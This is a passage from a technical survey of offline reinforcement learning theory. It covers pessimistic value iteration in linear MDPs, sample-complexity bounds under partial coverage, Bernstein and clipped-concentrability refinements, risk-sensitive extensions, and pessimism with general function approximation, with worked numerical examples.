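r_h(s,a) = φ(s,a)·θ_h and P_h(s'|s,a) = φ(s,a)·ν_h(s')

The vectors θ_h and ν_h(s') are unknown. For any function V, the Bellman update is linear in the features, with weights θ_h + Σ_{s'} V(s') ν_h(s'), so the class of linear functions is Bellman complete. The linear model is a strong assumption because the features must capture everything that affects the next state. A tabular MDP is the special case with one feature for each state-action pair.

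PEVI estimates the weights by ridge regression of r_h + V̂_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) on the features. With λ as the regularisation parameter, the penalty is

Γ_h(s,a) = β √(φ(s,a)ᵀ Λ_h⁻¹ φ(s,a)), where Λ_h = Σ φφᵀ + λI

and the sum in Λ_h runs over the K logged pairs at step h. The feature vectors with a given penalty form an ellipsoid that is longest in the directions with the most data. In Bayesian linear regression with unit noise, the square root is the standard deviation of the prediction at φ(s,a).

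Suppose there are two features, λ = 1, and the log has 9,999 records with φ = (1,0) and 99 with φ = (0,1). Then Λ_h has 10,000 and 100 on its diagonal, and the square root √(φᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ) is 0.01 at (1,0) and 0.1 at (0,1). It is only 0.080 at (0.6,0.8), which never occurs in the log but combines two directions that do. Coverage in a linear MDP therefore depends on directions in feature space, and a policy can visit state-action pairs missing from the log without a large penalty. In the tabular case, each pair has its own direction, and the penalty is β/√(N_h(s,a)+λ), where N_h(s,a) is the number of times the pair appears in the log at step h.

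The multiplier β has to be large enough to make Γ an uncertainty quantifier. Jin and colleagues set λ = 1 and

β = c·dH·√(ln(2dHK/δ))

for a constant c. The factor H reflects the range of the values. The factor d is larger than one would expect, because for a fixed function V the regression error would require only √d. But V̂_{h+1} is not fixed. PEVI computes it from later steps of the same trajectories, and these include the next states that the regression at step h uses. The proof deals with this by bounding the error for every function that V̂_{h+1} could turn out to be. Describing such a function takes a vector with d entries and a d×d matrix, so the logarithm of the number of functions to check grows like d², and its square root gives d.

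One remedy is to split the log into H parts and use a separate part for each step. This makes V̂_{h+1} independent of the data in the regression and reduces β to about √d·H, but each regression then has only K/H trajectories, which increases the error by a factor of √H. Splitting therefore tightens the bound when H is smaller than d. With 100 features and 10 steps, it would reduce the bound by a factor of about √(d/H), or roughly 3. Jin and colleagues use this version to extend PEVI to kernel regression, where the number of features can be infinite. Other nonlinear function classes need different arguments.

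### The rate when coverage is good

With this penalty, the general bound becomes

J_r(π*) − J_r(π̂) ≤ 2β Σ_h E_π*[√(φᵀ Λ_h⁻¹ φ)]

For a deterministic tabular problem, the sum is Σ_h 1/√(N_h+λ), where N_h is the number of times the best policy's state and action at step h appear in the log. If these counts are 400, 100 and 25 over three steps, the sum is about 0.35, and more than half of it comes from the step with 25 records.

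In general, the sum shrinks like 1/√K if the log covers the best policy's features well enough. Jin and colleagues state the condition as

Λ_h ⪰ I + c†·K·E_π*[φφᵀ]

for some constant c† > 0, where ⪰ means that the difference between the two matrices has no negative eigenvalues. Partial coverage leads to this condition: if the density ratio of π* is at most C* at each step, the condition holds on average with c† = 1/C*. Each of the d feature directions then adds at most 1/(c†K) under the square root, so each step contributes at most √(d/(c†K)). Multiplying by the H steps and by β gives

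J_r(π*) − J_r(π̂) ≤ constant · d^{3/2} H² √(ln(4dHK/δ)/K)

The constant in the bound scales as 1/√c†, or as √C* under partial coverage. If the feature vectors the best policy encounters span only r of the d dimensions, √r replaces one factor of √d.

Jin and colleagues also prove the same rate for a log that explores every feature direction, so in this analysis, exploring directions that the best policy never uses does not improve the rate in d, H or K.

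At this rate, bringing the shortfall below ε requires about d³H⁴/ε² trajectories. For d = 10 features, H = 10 steps and ε = 1 (a tenth of the maximum return), that is 10 million trajectories, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### The lower bound and the remaining gap

No algorithm can avoid the intrinsic uncertainty altogether. Jin and colleagues show that for every algorithm there are a linear MDP and a log for which the expected ratio

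(suboptimality of π̂) / Σ_h E_π*[√(φᵀ Λ_h⁻¹ φ)]

is at least a fixed positive constant.

Their construction has three states and at least three actions. The action taken at the first step leads to either a good state, which gives a reward of 1 at every later step, or a bad state, which gives 0, and the process stays in that state until the end. Action 1 reaches the good state with probability p* in one version of the problem, and action 2 does in the other. In each version, every other action reaches it with a smaller probability p. Choosing one of these other actions reduces the expected total reward by (p*−p)(H−1).

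The proof uses Le Cam's method, which makes the two versions different enough for a mistake to cause a large loss but so similar that they cannot be reliably distinguished from the log. Suppose the log has 100 trials of each action, p = 0.5, p* = 0.55 and H = 11. The best strategy chooses whichever of actions 1 and 2 succeeded more often, and is wrong about 24% of the time. Each mistake causes a loss of 0.5, so the average loss is about 0.12. If both actions have n trials, the hardest gap p*−p is of order 1/√n and the loss is of order H/√n, the same order as the sum in the denominator.

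Jin and colleagues describe PEVI as minimax optimal up to factors of the dimension and horizon. The upper bound contains a factor of β that the lower bound lacks, so for 100 features and 10 steps the two differ by a factor of roughly 1,000, before constants and logarithms. Zanette and colleagues narrowed this gap in 2021 by proving a stronger lower bound. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Xiong, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives the remaining gap as a factor of √d·H, or about 100 in the same example.

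Xiong and colleagues remove the extra factor of √d without splitting the dataset. They write V̂_{h+1} as the optimal value function V*_{h+1} plus a difference. Since V*_{h+1} does not depend on the data, bounding its regression error requires only a factor of √d. The difference does depend on the data, but it shrinks enough as K grows that its contribution is negligible. The algorithm is still PEVI, with β reduced to about √d·H. Penalties that use the variance of the next state's value, as in *Near-optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Representation* (2022), can also improve the dependence on H, and with them Xiong and colleagues match their own lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

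To get this improvement, Xiong and colleagues assume that the logged data cover every feature direction, meaning that the smallest eigenvalue κ of the average φφᵀ is positive. They need this assumption to show that the difference is small everywhere, but it is a form of the full coverage that pessimism was meant to make unnecessary. Their variance-based result also requires on the order of d²H⁶/κ trajectories, and κ cannot exceed 1/d. With 100 features and 10 steps, that is at least about 10¹² trajectories, so the result is mainly asymptotic.

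### What "no coverage assumption" means

Jin and colleagues call their guarantee for PEVI "assumption-free" because it holds for any compliant log from a linear MDP. Poor coverage makes the bound larger, as it does with 2U(π*), but the bound still holds.

Suppose the log in the bandit example had 4 pulls of the good arm and 10,000 pulls of one poor arm. The poor arm's lower bound would be about 0.48 and the good arm's at most 0.025, so the pessimistic learner would choose the poor arm and lose 0.1. The bound on its loss would be 2 × 0.975 = 1.95, which is uninformative because no loss can exceed 1. The comparison with the well-covered arm is still informative, since the learner can be at most about 0.04 worse than that arm. The bound is also uninformative in a linear MDP if the best policy always depends on a feature direction missing from the log, because the penalty there is of order β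 and the bound exceeds the maximum return H.

The theorem also assumes that the MDP is linear in known features. Compliance can fail too, for example in a hospital log, if doctors gave higher doses to sicker patients and the records omit how sick each patient was. The logged outcomes would then differ from what the same doses would produce under a new dosing rule, and the penalty does not account for that error.

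A user cannot evaluate the bound because it is an average over trajectories of π*, which is unknown. The user can, however, compute V̂_1. By the equation in the proof of the decomposition, V̂_1 is a lower bound on the expected return of the learned policy π̂ whenever Γ is an uncertainty quantifier.

This guarantee requires a very large amount of data to be useful. The proof needs a constant c with c²/4 ≥ 36 + 8 ln(64c²), so c must be about 22 or more. For 10 features, 10 steps, a million trajectories and 95% confidence, β is then about 10,300. For a feature vector of length 1, the square root in the penalty is at least about 1/√K = 0.001, so the penalty is at least about 10.3 everywhere. The maximum return is 10, so PEVI would set practically every estimate to zero and have no basis for choosing between actions. A much smaller β would make the algorithm usable, but the theorem would no longer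 guarantee that V̂_1 is a lower bound.

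## How much data is needed in finite problems (2021–2026)

The PEVI guarantee requires so much data partly because it must hold for any linear features. In a finite problem with S states and A actions, the dimension d is SA, and the penalty multiplier β grows in proportion to d. A penalty based on counts of each state-action pair in the log can be much smaller. Since 2021, theorists have used such counts to bound how much data a finite problem needs under partial coverage, and their upper and lower bounds now nearly match.

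### Value iteration with a lower confidence bound

Rashidinejad and colleagues analysed VI-LCB, a relative of PEVI for finite discounted problems (LCB stands for lower confidence bound). It estimates rewards and transition probabilities by their averages in the log, then repeats the Bellman update while subtracting

b(s,a) = (1/(1−γ)) · √(L/N(s,a))

Here N(s,a) is the number of times the pair appears and L is a constant times a logarithm. This is a Hoeffding penalty, so the only information it uses about the next state is the range of possible values, 1/(1−γ). The algorithm runs for about ln(n)/(1−γ) rounds and uses a separate part of the log in each, as in the split-log version of PEVI. It updates a state's value and action only if the new value is higher.

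With n records, the expected suboptimality is at most of order √(SC*/((1−γ)⁵n)), ignoring logarithms. Most of this formula follows from the argument for PEVI, which limits the loss to 2/(1−γ) times the average penalty along the best policy's path. A pair appears about nμ(s,a) times, and partial coverage makes this at least n·d*(s,a)/C*, where d* is the occupancy measure of π*. Hence

Σ d*(s,a) / √(nμ(s,a)) ≤ Σ √(C*·d*(s,a)/n) ≤ √(SC*/n)

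The last step applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It gives S rather than SA because a deterministic π* takes only one action in each state, so the number of actions affects the bound only through a logarithm. The penalty and the loss formula each contribute a factor of 1/(1−γ), which together put 1/(1−γ)⁴ under the square root. Splitting the logged data across the rounds raises the exponent to five.

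Limiting the shortfall to ε therefore takes about SC*/((1−γ)⁵ε²) records. For the engine problem, with C* = 4.43 and ε = 1 (a tenth of the maximum return), this is about 890,000 records. The full-coverage bound for fitted Q-iteration gave 330 million for the same log.

### Data from an expert

With purely expert data (C* = 1), imitation reaches an error of order 1/n, much better than 1/√n. But a learner seldom knows C*, so Rashidinejad and colleagues wanted one algorithm that achieves the best possible rate at every C* without needing its value.

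They succeeded for contextual bandits, in which each problem consists of one decision in a randomly drawn state. With at least two states, the pessimistic rule loses at most about

√(S(C*−1)/n) + S/n

and no algorithm can do better in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. With 100 states and 100,000 records, the first term is 0.032 for C* = 2 and 0.0032 for C* = 1.01, and it disappears for purely expert data. The second term remains even then. A state with a probability of about 1/n may well be missing from the log, which leaves the learner to guess there, and S such states have a total probability of S/n.

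The single-state bandit is an exception. If C* is below 2, the best arm has more than half of the expected pulls, so a learner who knows this can choose the arm with the most pulls. When the best arm gets 80% of the pulls and n = 100, the expected loss of this most-pulled rule is below 10⁻⁹, while the pessimistic rule has a guarantee of only about √(C*/n), or 0.11. A larger penalty makes the pessimistic rule behave more like the most-pulled rule, but Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single penalty setting is optimal for both C* = 1.5 and C* = 6.

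Choosing the most common action in the log is no longer reliable when there are two or more states. A wrong action can be the most common one in states with a total probability of up to C*−1, so with C* = 1.1 this rule can lose 0.1 however much data there is.

For full MDPs, VI-LCB achieves about S/((1−γ)⁴n) when C*−1 is at most of order 1/n, up to logarithms and the horizon. The lower bound for any algorithm is of order

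√(S(C*−1)/((1−γ)³n)) + S/((1−γ)²n)

When C* is only slightly above 1 but outside that narrow range, the upper bound still contains C* where the lower bound has C*−1. Rashidinejad and colleagues conjecture that the algorithm is optimal here too and that their analysis is too loose. In a contextual bandit, the algorithm chooses an action with far more records than the others because its penalty is much smaller. In an MDP, overestimating the value of a later state can outweigh that difference in penalties. They closed the gap between the bounds in a three-step example, but they had to treat large and small differences between the actions' values separately.

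### Bernstein penalties

The other discrepancy is in how the bounds depend on the horizon. The required number of records scales as 1/(1−γ)⁵ in the upper bound and 1/(1−γ)³ in the lower bound, a 10,000-fold difference at γ = 0.99.

A Hoeffding penalty treats every transition as if the next state could be worth anything between the minimum and the maximum. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, use the variance of the next state's value instead. Their algorithm is PEVI for finite problems of horizon H, with the penalty

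Γ_h(s,a) = 2√(Var·ι/N_h(s,a)) + 14Hι/N_h(s,a)

Var is the estimated variance of the reward plus the next state's value, and ι = ln(HSA/δ). Penalties of this form come from Bernstein's inequality, which is tighter than Hoeffding's for averages of low-variance quantities.

Fewer trajectories are enough because the variances cannot be large at every step. Under a fixed policy, the one-step variances along a trajectory add up, on average, to the variance of the total reward, which is at most H²/4 because the total lies between 0 and H. Bounding each of the H steps separately would allow H²/4 per step, or H³/4 in all. Bounding the sum instead reduces the requirement from H⁴SC*/ε² trajectories, which Yin and Wang prove for the Hoeffding version, to H³SC*/ε².

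In the discounted case, the variance averaged over d* is at most 2/(γ²(1−γ)), while the largest single variance can be of order 1/(1−γ)². Using the average instead of the largest removes one factor of 1/(1−γ), and not splitting the log removes the other.

The second term of the penalty shrinks faster than the first but starts much larger. For example, if H = 10, ι = 11.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the first term is 0.034 and the second is 0.161 after 10,000 records of a pair. The first becomes larger only after about 225,000 records. The burn-in is the amount of data needed before the first, or leading, term dominates.

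Xie and colleagues, in *Policy Finetuning* (2021), reduced the data requirement through variance reduction, which accurately estimates the Bellman update of a fixed reference function and then corrects for the small difference from the current value function. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that this method's bound approaches the optimal order only after an enormous burn-in. Shi and colleagues (2022) studied pessimistic Q-learning, which updates a table of Q-values without storing a transition model, and showed that variance reduction also lowers the amount of data it needs.

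*Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* removes the burn-in. Its algorithm runs value iteration on the estimated model with a Bernstein penalty, using all the logged data in every round. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, give the resulting sample requirement as SC*_clipped/((1−γ)³ε²), where C*_clipped is never larger than C*.

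| Result | Method | Data for a shortfall of ε |
|---|---|---|
| Rashidinejad and colleagues | Hoeffding penalty, split log | SC*/((1−γ)⁵ε²) records |
| Yin and Wang | Hoeffding penalty | H⁴SC*/ε² trajectories |
| Yin and Wang | Bernstein penalty | H³SC*/ε² trajectories |
| Xie and colleagues | Variance reduction | H⁴SC*/ε² records, after a burn-in |
| *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* | Bernstein penalty, whole log | SC*_clipped/((1−γ)³ε²) records |
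| Rashidinejad and colleagues | Lower bound for any algorithm | S(C*−1)/((1−γ)³ε²) + S/((1−γ)²ε) records |

The table omits constants and logarithms. Each trajectory contains H records, so H³ trajectories contain H⁴ records. In the engine problem, the optimal rate reduces the requirement from 890,000 records to about 8,900, and the lower bound is about 7,100.

### Clipped concentrability

A single busy state can make C* large even if the log has plenty of records there. The clipped coefficient limits the numerator of the density ratio:

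C*_clipped = max over (s,a) of min{d*(s,a), 1/S} / μ(s,a)

Suppose there are 1,000 states, and the best policy spends half its time in one of them and divides the rest evenly among the others. In the log, 1% of records are of the best action in the busy state, and 0.05% are of the best action in each other state. Then C* is 0.5/0.01 = 50, but C*_clipped is only about 1. A log of a million records has 10,000 for the busy state's best action and 500 for each of the others, so the learner has plenty of data for the busy state.

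Clipping works because the proof requires only a bound on the sum of d*(s,a)/(nμ(s,a)) over the pairs that π* visits. At most S of these pairs have d* ≤ 1/S, and each adds at most C*_clipped/n, so together they add at most S·C*_clipped/n. For the pairs with larger d*, 1/μ(s,a) is at most S·C*_clipped and the weights d* sum to at most 1, so together they also add at most S·C*_clipped/n.

### Bounds for a particular problem

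The rates above hold for the hardest problem with a given S, C* and horizon. Most problems are easier, and Yin and Wang prove a bound that reflects this. With K trajectories, the suboptimality of their algorithm is nearly

Σ_h Σ_{s,a} d_h*(s,a) · √(Var_h(s,a) / (K·μ_h(s,a)))

where Var_h(s,a) is the true variance of the reward plus the optimal value of the next state. They assume only that the log's distribution gives some weight to every pair the optimal policy visits. The formula weights each pair by how often the best policy visits it and how unpredictable its outcome is, so poor coverage of a pair with a predictable outcome does little harm.

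This makes a large difference in the engine example. The pair with the worst coverage is replacing at high mileage, with a ratio of 4.43. But replacement always brings the mileage back to low, so its variance is zero and it drops out of the formula. All the uncertainty comes from keeping a low-mileage engine, which the log covers well. There the next state is worth 5.34 or 4.31 with equal probability, a standard deviation of 0.52 when values could range up to 10. In a discounted version of the formula, a shortfall of 0.1 takes about 3,500 records, compared with about 890,000 at the optimal worst-case rate. (Both figures ignore constants and logarithms, and the smaller one also ignores the lower-order term.)

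When every transition and reward is deterministic, the sum is zero, leaving only a term that shrinks like 1/K instead of 1/√K. A Hoeffding penalty cannot benefit from this because it includes the factor H regardless of the variances.

Yin and Wang also prove a lower bound of nearly the same form for each individual problem. This local minimax bound shows that no algorithm can do much better on both the given problem and a suitably chosen similar one. The second problem is needed because an algorithm with the answer to the first built in would do well on the first alone. Like the bound for PEVI, however, the formula contains d* and the true variances, which the user doesn't know.

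### Is pessimism necessary?

These lower bounds limit what any algorithm can do, but they do not show that a good algorithm must be pessimistic. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) argue that the usual optimality claims give no reason to prefer pessimism.

They study bandits with k arms, where N_i is the number of pulls of arm i, and consider all rules that choose the arm with the highest

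average reward + α/√N_i

The rule is pessimistic if α is negative, greedy if it is zero and optimistic if it is positive. Xiao and colleagues hold the pull counts fixed and take the worst case over reward distributions with means between 0 and 1. Every algorithm can then lose an amount of order 1/√N_min, where N_min is the smallest count. Every rule in the family matches this bound up to a logarithmic factor, provided |α| is no larger than an ordinary confidence bound requires. An optimistic rule therefore has the same worst-case guarantee as a pessimistic one, even though optimism cannot lead to exploration here.

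The mean of the least-pulled arm is uncertain by about 1/√N_min in either direction. An algorithm can therefore lose about this much by favouring the arm when it is worse than it looks, or by avoiding it when it is better.

The rules can perform very differently on particular problems. In the earlier example with one good arm and 100 poor ones, suppose the good arm has 4 pulls and each poor arm has 10,000. The pessimistic rule then loses 0.1, while the optimistic rule picks the good arm because that arm's upper bound is at least 0.975 and the poor arms' upper bounds are about 0.52. With the original counts, the pessimistic rule picks the good arm and the optimistic rule picks a poor one.

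Xiao and colleagues prove that no offline algorithm can always stay within a constant factor of the best reasonable rule for the problem at hand, although online bandit algorithms can do so in the limit of long runs. Their proof uses two two-armed bandits that differ in which arm is better. A rule that favours the first arm does very well on one bandit and badly on the other, and a rule that favours the second arm does the opposite. No rule that favours neither arm can match both, and the ratio between the losses grows without limit as the amount of logged data grows.

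This theorem weakens the case for pessimism less than it seems to, because it concerns ratios between very small losses. With 100 pulls of each arm, the proof uses bandits whose arms have means of 1 and 0, and the greedy rule loses less than 10⁻¹² on average. The example with 4 pulls of the good arm is a stronger objection to pessimism because the loss there is substantial.

The case for pessimism depends on which logs one expects. Rashidinejad and colleagues restrict the worst case to logs that cover the best arm. For any n ≥ 500, there is then a bandit with C* at most 1.1 on which greedy choice loses nearly 0.3, whereas the pessimistic rule loses at most about 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. A worst-case analysis with fixed pull counts does not show this difference, because a single arm with few pulls makes 1/√N_min large for every rule.

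Xiao and colleagues propose a criterion that favours pessimism. They divide a rule's loss by the difficulty of estimating the best arm's mean when that arm is already known. For the pessimistic rule, this ratio is at most of order √(ln n) on every problem, where n is the total number of pulls. For the greedy and optimistic rules, the ratio exceeds √(ln n) by an unbounded factor under some sequences of pull counts. Accepting this criterion means giving mistakes little weight when the log contains little information about the best arm, and more weight when it contains a lot.

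Optimism needs rather special data to outperform pessimism, because it does well if the log covers all the arms that are worse than some good one, while pessimism needs only one well-covered good arm. If five of ten arms, chosen at random, have a very large number of pulls and the others have one each, Xiao and colleagues' upper bound on loss is lower for pessimism than for optimism with probability at least 99.6%. This compares bounds, not actual losses, but their simulations show the same pattern. With two arms, each rule does better on half of the problems, and pessimism's share approaches 100% as the number of arms grows.

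Pessimism probably has a larger advantage on real logs than on logs of randomly chosen arms, because the people who produced the real logs were usually trying to choose well. A log from a deliberate search for failures could be an exception. Pessimism also gives a lower bound on the value of the chosen policy, which is useful even when the policy is far from optimal.

### Risk measures

All these results concern average reward. But a doctor may prefer a treatment with a slightly lower average benefit if it makes severe harm less likely. Two papers from 2026 extend pessimism to objectives of this kind.

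Bahrami and colleagues use the entropic risk measure,

ρ(X) = −(1/η) ln E[exp(−ηX)]

For positive η, ρ gives extra weight to low outcomes. If X is 0 or 10 with equal probability and η = 0.5, then ρ(X) is 1.37, although the mean is 5. Negative η makes ρ risk-seeking, and as η approaches zero, ρ(X) approaches the mean. In the recursive version, ρ replaces the average over next states in every Bellman update. The algorithm is value iteration with a Bernstein-type penalty adapted to ρ.

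They prove that any algorithm needs, in the worst case, a number of records of order

SC*_clipped / ((1−γ)η²ε²) · (e^{η/(1−γ)} + e^{−η/(1−γ)} − 2)

As η approaches zero, this becomes the familiar SC*_clipped/((1−γ)³ε²). For γ = 0.9 and η = 1, it is about 220 times as large as that limit. The exponential appears because very rare events can matter. Suppose the next state is almost always worth 10 but is worth 0 with probability e^{−10}, or about one in 22,000. With η = 1, that possibility reduces ρ by 0.69 but the mean by less than 0.001. Estimating ρ accurately therefore requires enough records to show how often such an event happens.

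The first part of the pessimistic argument still works, since the estimated value is a lower bound on the learned policy's value and only the error for π* remains. What changes is how errors accumulate along the path of π*. In the ordinary case, the error at a state is at most twice the penalty there plus γ times the average error at the next state. Repeating this step gives an average of the penalties, weighted by d*. But ρ contains a logarithm of an average, so the error at the next state no longer enters as an average under the transition probabilities. Bahrami and colleagues replace that average with the largest error at any state, which gives

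largest error ≤ 2/(1−γ) · max_s b(s,π*(s))

They control the maximum through coverage by dividing by d*_min, the smallest weight that the best policy gives to any state. Their upper bound therefore exceeds the lower bound by a factor of 1/((1−γ)d*_min). It is infinite if the best policy never visits some state, even though no data on such a state is needed. Because d*_min cannot exceed 1/S, the upper bound grows at least as fast as S², although they describe their dependence on S as optimal. They leave open whether a better proof can remove d*_min.

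Even so, this improves on an earlier bound for the risk-averse case, which depends on a form of all-policy coverage and has e^{2η/(1−γ)} instead of e^{η/(1−γ)}.

Wan, Li and Wu (2026), in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, cover many risk measures, but only for single decisions. They estimate the distribution of a policy's reward by reweighting the logged data, which requires knowing the behaviour policy's probabilities. If R(π) bounds the error of the estimated cumulative distribution at every reward level, and a change of x in the distribution changes the risk measure by at most Lx, then LR(π) is a valid penalty and the suboptimality is at most 2LR(π*). The only change in the proof is that the error in the distribution replaces the error in the mean, and coverage of the best policy is still enough.

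In exchange for this generality, the bound scales with the Lipschitz constant L. For rewards between 0 and D, L is D for the mean and D/(1−α) for conditional value-at-risk, the average over a tail of the distribution with probability 1−α. For a 5% tail, L is 20D, so the bound requires 400 times as much data as for the mean. For entropic risk, L grows exponentially with ηD. Wan and colleagues say that general risk criteria add no statistical difficulty, which is true of the 1/√n rate but not of the constant. Their lower bound matches the dependence on the number of records, the complexity of the policy class and the coverage of the best policy, but it does not show that the factor L is unavoidable.

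Their penalty also stays finite for policies that the log covers only partly. If the behaviour policy never takes a policy's chosen action in 5% of the recorded contexts, the estimate uses the worst reward in those contexts and R(π) increases by 0.05. An earlier pessimistic method for average reward gave every partly covered policy an infinite penalty, so it had no guarantee when the best policy was only partly covered.

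## Pessimism with function approximation (2021–2026)

The penalties described so far depend on counts or on known linear features. For a neural network or another general function class, nobody has a practical way to compute a valid bound on the error at every state and action. Bellman completeness does not solve the problem. PEVI subtracts a penalty and then applies the next Bellman update to the result, which may lie outside the class, and completeness only concerns functions inside it. (Linear MDPs avoid this difficulty because the update of any function is linear in the features.)

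The general argument for pessimism requires only an estimate Ĵ(π) for each policy that never exceeds J_r(π) and is close to it for the best policy. This is a much weaker requirement than a penalty at every state. Since 2021, theorists have obtained such estimates by searching over the value functions or models that fit the logged data, and by training a critic adversarially against the policy. Others reweight the logged data to resemble the data the best policy would generate.

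### Value functions that fit the log

Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, search over value functions. They start from a class F of candidate Q-functions with values between 0 and V_max = 1/(1−γ), a class Π of policies and a fixed starting state s_0. Write f(s,π) for the average of f(s,a) over π's actions, and B^π for the Bellman operator that evaluates π. For each policy π, the method does the following:

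1. For each f in F, average the squared residual (f(s,a) − r − γf(s',π))² over the log.
2. Subtract the smallest average that any g in F achieves against the same targets, using (g(s,a) − r − γf(s',π))². Call the difference E(f,π).
3. Keep every f with E(f,π) ≤ ε. These functions form the version space of π.
4. Let Ĵ(π) be the lowest value of f(s_0,π) in the version space.

The algorithm returns the policy with the highest Ĵ(π).

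The subtraction in step 2 removes the noise in the targets. In the engine example, the next state after keeping a low-mileage engine is random, so even the true Q-function of the best policy has an average squared residual of 0.217 there. Without the subtraction, the method would favour functions that assign similar values to the possible next states. Under completeness, B^π f is in the function class, so the best g approximates it and the average squared residual of g measures only the noise.

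Taking the minimum only at the starting state makes the estimate less pessimistic than PEVI's. Suppose a policy moves from the start to state A or state B with equal probability, and only two functions fit the log. One gives A a value of 2 and B a value of 8, and the other reverses these values. Ignoring discounting, both give the start a value of 5, so Ĵ is 5. A method that needs a lower bound at every state must use 2 for both A and B, which gives 2 at the start, even though neither function gives a value that low there.

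### Proof of the bound

Suppose F contains Q^π for every policy π in Π and is complete under every B^π. Let L = ln(|F||Π|/δ). The proof has four steps.

1. With high probability, E(Q^π,π) is at most 139·V_max²·L/n for every π at once. If ε is set to this value, every version space contains the true Q^π, so Ĵ(π) ≤ J_r(π). The general argument then limits the shortfall to J_r(π*) − Ĵ(π*).

2. Let f be the function that attains Ĵ(π*). Adding up the discounted differences f(s_t,a_t) − γf(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) along the path of π* leaves only f(s_0,π*) on average. Hence

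   J_r(π*) − f(s_0,π*) = 1/(1−γ) · Σ d*(s,a) [(B^{π*}f)(s,a) − f(s,a)]

3. An average is at most the corresponding root mean square. Let C be the largest ratio, over the functions in F, of the mean squared Bellman error under d* to the mean squared Bellman error under μ. The sum in step 2 is then at most √C times the root-mean-square Bellman error of f under μ.

4. Since f is in the version space and the class is complete, that error is at most about 27·V_max·√(L/n).

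Together these give

J_r(π*) − J_r(π̂) ≤ 27 · V_max/(1−γ) · √(C·L/n)

Steps 2 to 4 involve only π*, so partial coverage is enough. Completeness is also needed only for B^{π*}, but π* is unknown in advance, so the assumption has to hold for every policy.

In the engine example, C is at most C* = 4.43. Ignoring the constant and L, reducing the shortfall to 1 takes about 44,000 records, far fewer than fitted Q-iteration needs. Including the constant multiplies that number by about 730. L can also matter despite being logarithmic, because its ln|F| term measures how rich the function class is.

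The coefficient C never exceeds the density ratio C* and can be much smaller. A policy may visit quite different states from those in the log and still have C near 1, provided that no function in F has larger Bellman errors on the policy's distribution than on the log's. The log can therefore cover a policy through generalisation, as with PEVI's elliptical penalty.

The full theorem of Xie and colleagues also covers a log that misses part of the best policy's path. Suppose the policy spends 1% of its time at a state-action pair with a density ratio of 10,000, and every other ratio is at most 2. A bound with C = 10,000 would be useless. The proof can instead set that pair aside, use a coefficient of about 2 for the rest, and add a term for the 1%. With γ = 0.9, the added term is at most 1.9, out of a maximum return of 10, and it is smaller if the functions in the version space agree about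 the pair. The split exists only in the proof, so the user doesn't have to choose it, whereas MBS-PI and MBS-QI need a density threshold as an input.

If μ is the occupancy measure of a behaviour policy in Π, that policy has C = 1. The learned policy is then worse than the behaviour policy by at most a term of order 1/√n, no matter how poorly the data cover other policies.

For linear functions, the bound resembles PEVI's but has √d where PEVI's has d, so with 100 features the same guarantee would require about 100 times less data. This comparison assumes a small number of actions. Xie and colleagues found that an earlier proof for greedy policies had missed a factor that depends on the number of actions. They replaced greedy policies with softmax policies, which choose actions with probabilities proportional to an exponential of a linear score.

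### The cost of computation

The algorithm as stated has to evaluate every policy in Π pessimistically, which is not feasible for a large class. Xie and colleagues therefore give a practical version, pessimistic soft policy iteration (PSPI), which starts from the uniform policy and repeats two steps:

1. Find the f_t in F that minimises f(s_0,π_t) + λE(f,π_t).
2. Set π_{t+1}(a|s) in proportion to π_t(a|s)·exp(ηf_t(s,a)).

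After T rounds, the algorithm draws one of the policies at random and follows it for the whole trajectory. Step 1 is a regularised regression, which for linear functions means minimising a quadratic.

The guarantee is weaker because each policy depends on all the earlier critics. The number of policies the algorithm could produce therefore grows exponentially with T, and the statistical error grows like (T/n)^{1/3}. The optimisation error shrinks like 1/√T. Balancing the two gives T of order n^{2/5} and a shortfall of order n^{−1/5}, so halving the error takes 32 times as much data, rather than the four times needed at the usual 1/√n rate. For linear functions the rate improves to n^{−1/3}, because the softmax policies form a class whose complexity hardly depends on T.

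### Models that fit the log

Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, avoid the completeness assumption by searching over transition models. Their algorithm, constrained pessimistic policy optimisation (CPPO), takes a class M of models that contains the true one and treats the reward as known:

1. Find the model in M under which the logged transitions are most likely.
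2. Keep every model whose average log-likelihood is within a small margin of the best. (Another version keeps models whose predictions are close to the best model's on the logged pairs.)
3. Return the policy whose lowest value under any remaining model is highest.

The true model survives step 2 with high probability, so the lowest value is a valid lower bound and the general argument applies again. What remains is the error for π*. If two models differ by a total variation distance TV(s,a) in their predictions at each pair, the values of π* under them differ by at most 1/(1−γ)² times the average of TV(s,a) over d*. Moving this average from d* to the log introduces a coverage coefficient C†, which is at most C*, and

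J_r(π*) − J_r(π̂) ≤ constant/(1−γ)² · √(C†·ln(|M|/δ)/n)

CPPO's bound has the same horizon factor as the one for Bellman-consistent pessimism, but it requires no completeness assumption and has no ln|Π| term. A model determines the value of every policy, including policies that depend on the whole history, so CPPO can compete with all of them. This is useful if the log covers a good history-dependent policy but not the optimal policy.

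Extra structure in the model can reduce the coverage requirement. If the state has ten independent components and the best policy visits some value of each twice as often as the log does, the joint density ratio can reach 2^10, or 1,024. For factored MDPs, in which each component depends on only a few others, Uehara and Sun show that it is enough to bound the density ratio component by component. They also treat low-rank MDPs, which are like linear MDPs except that the features are unknown. For these, the log has to cover only the directions of the true features that the best policy uses, and the behaviour policy must give some probability to each action the best policy takes.

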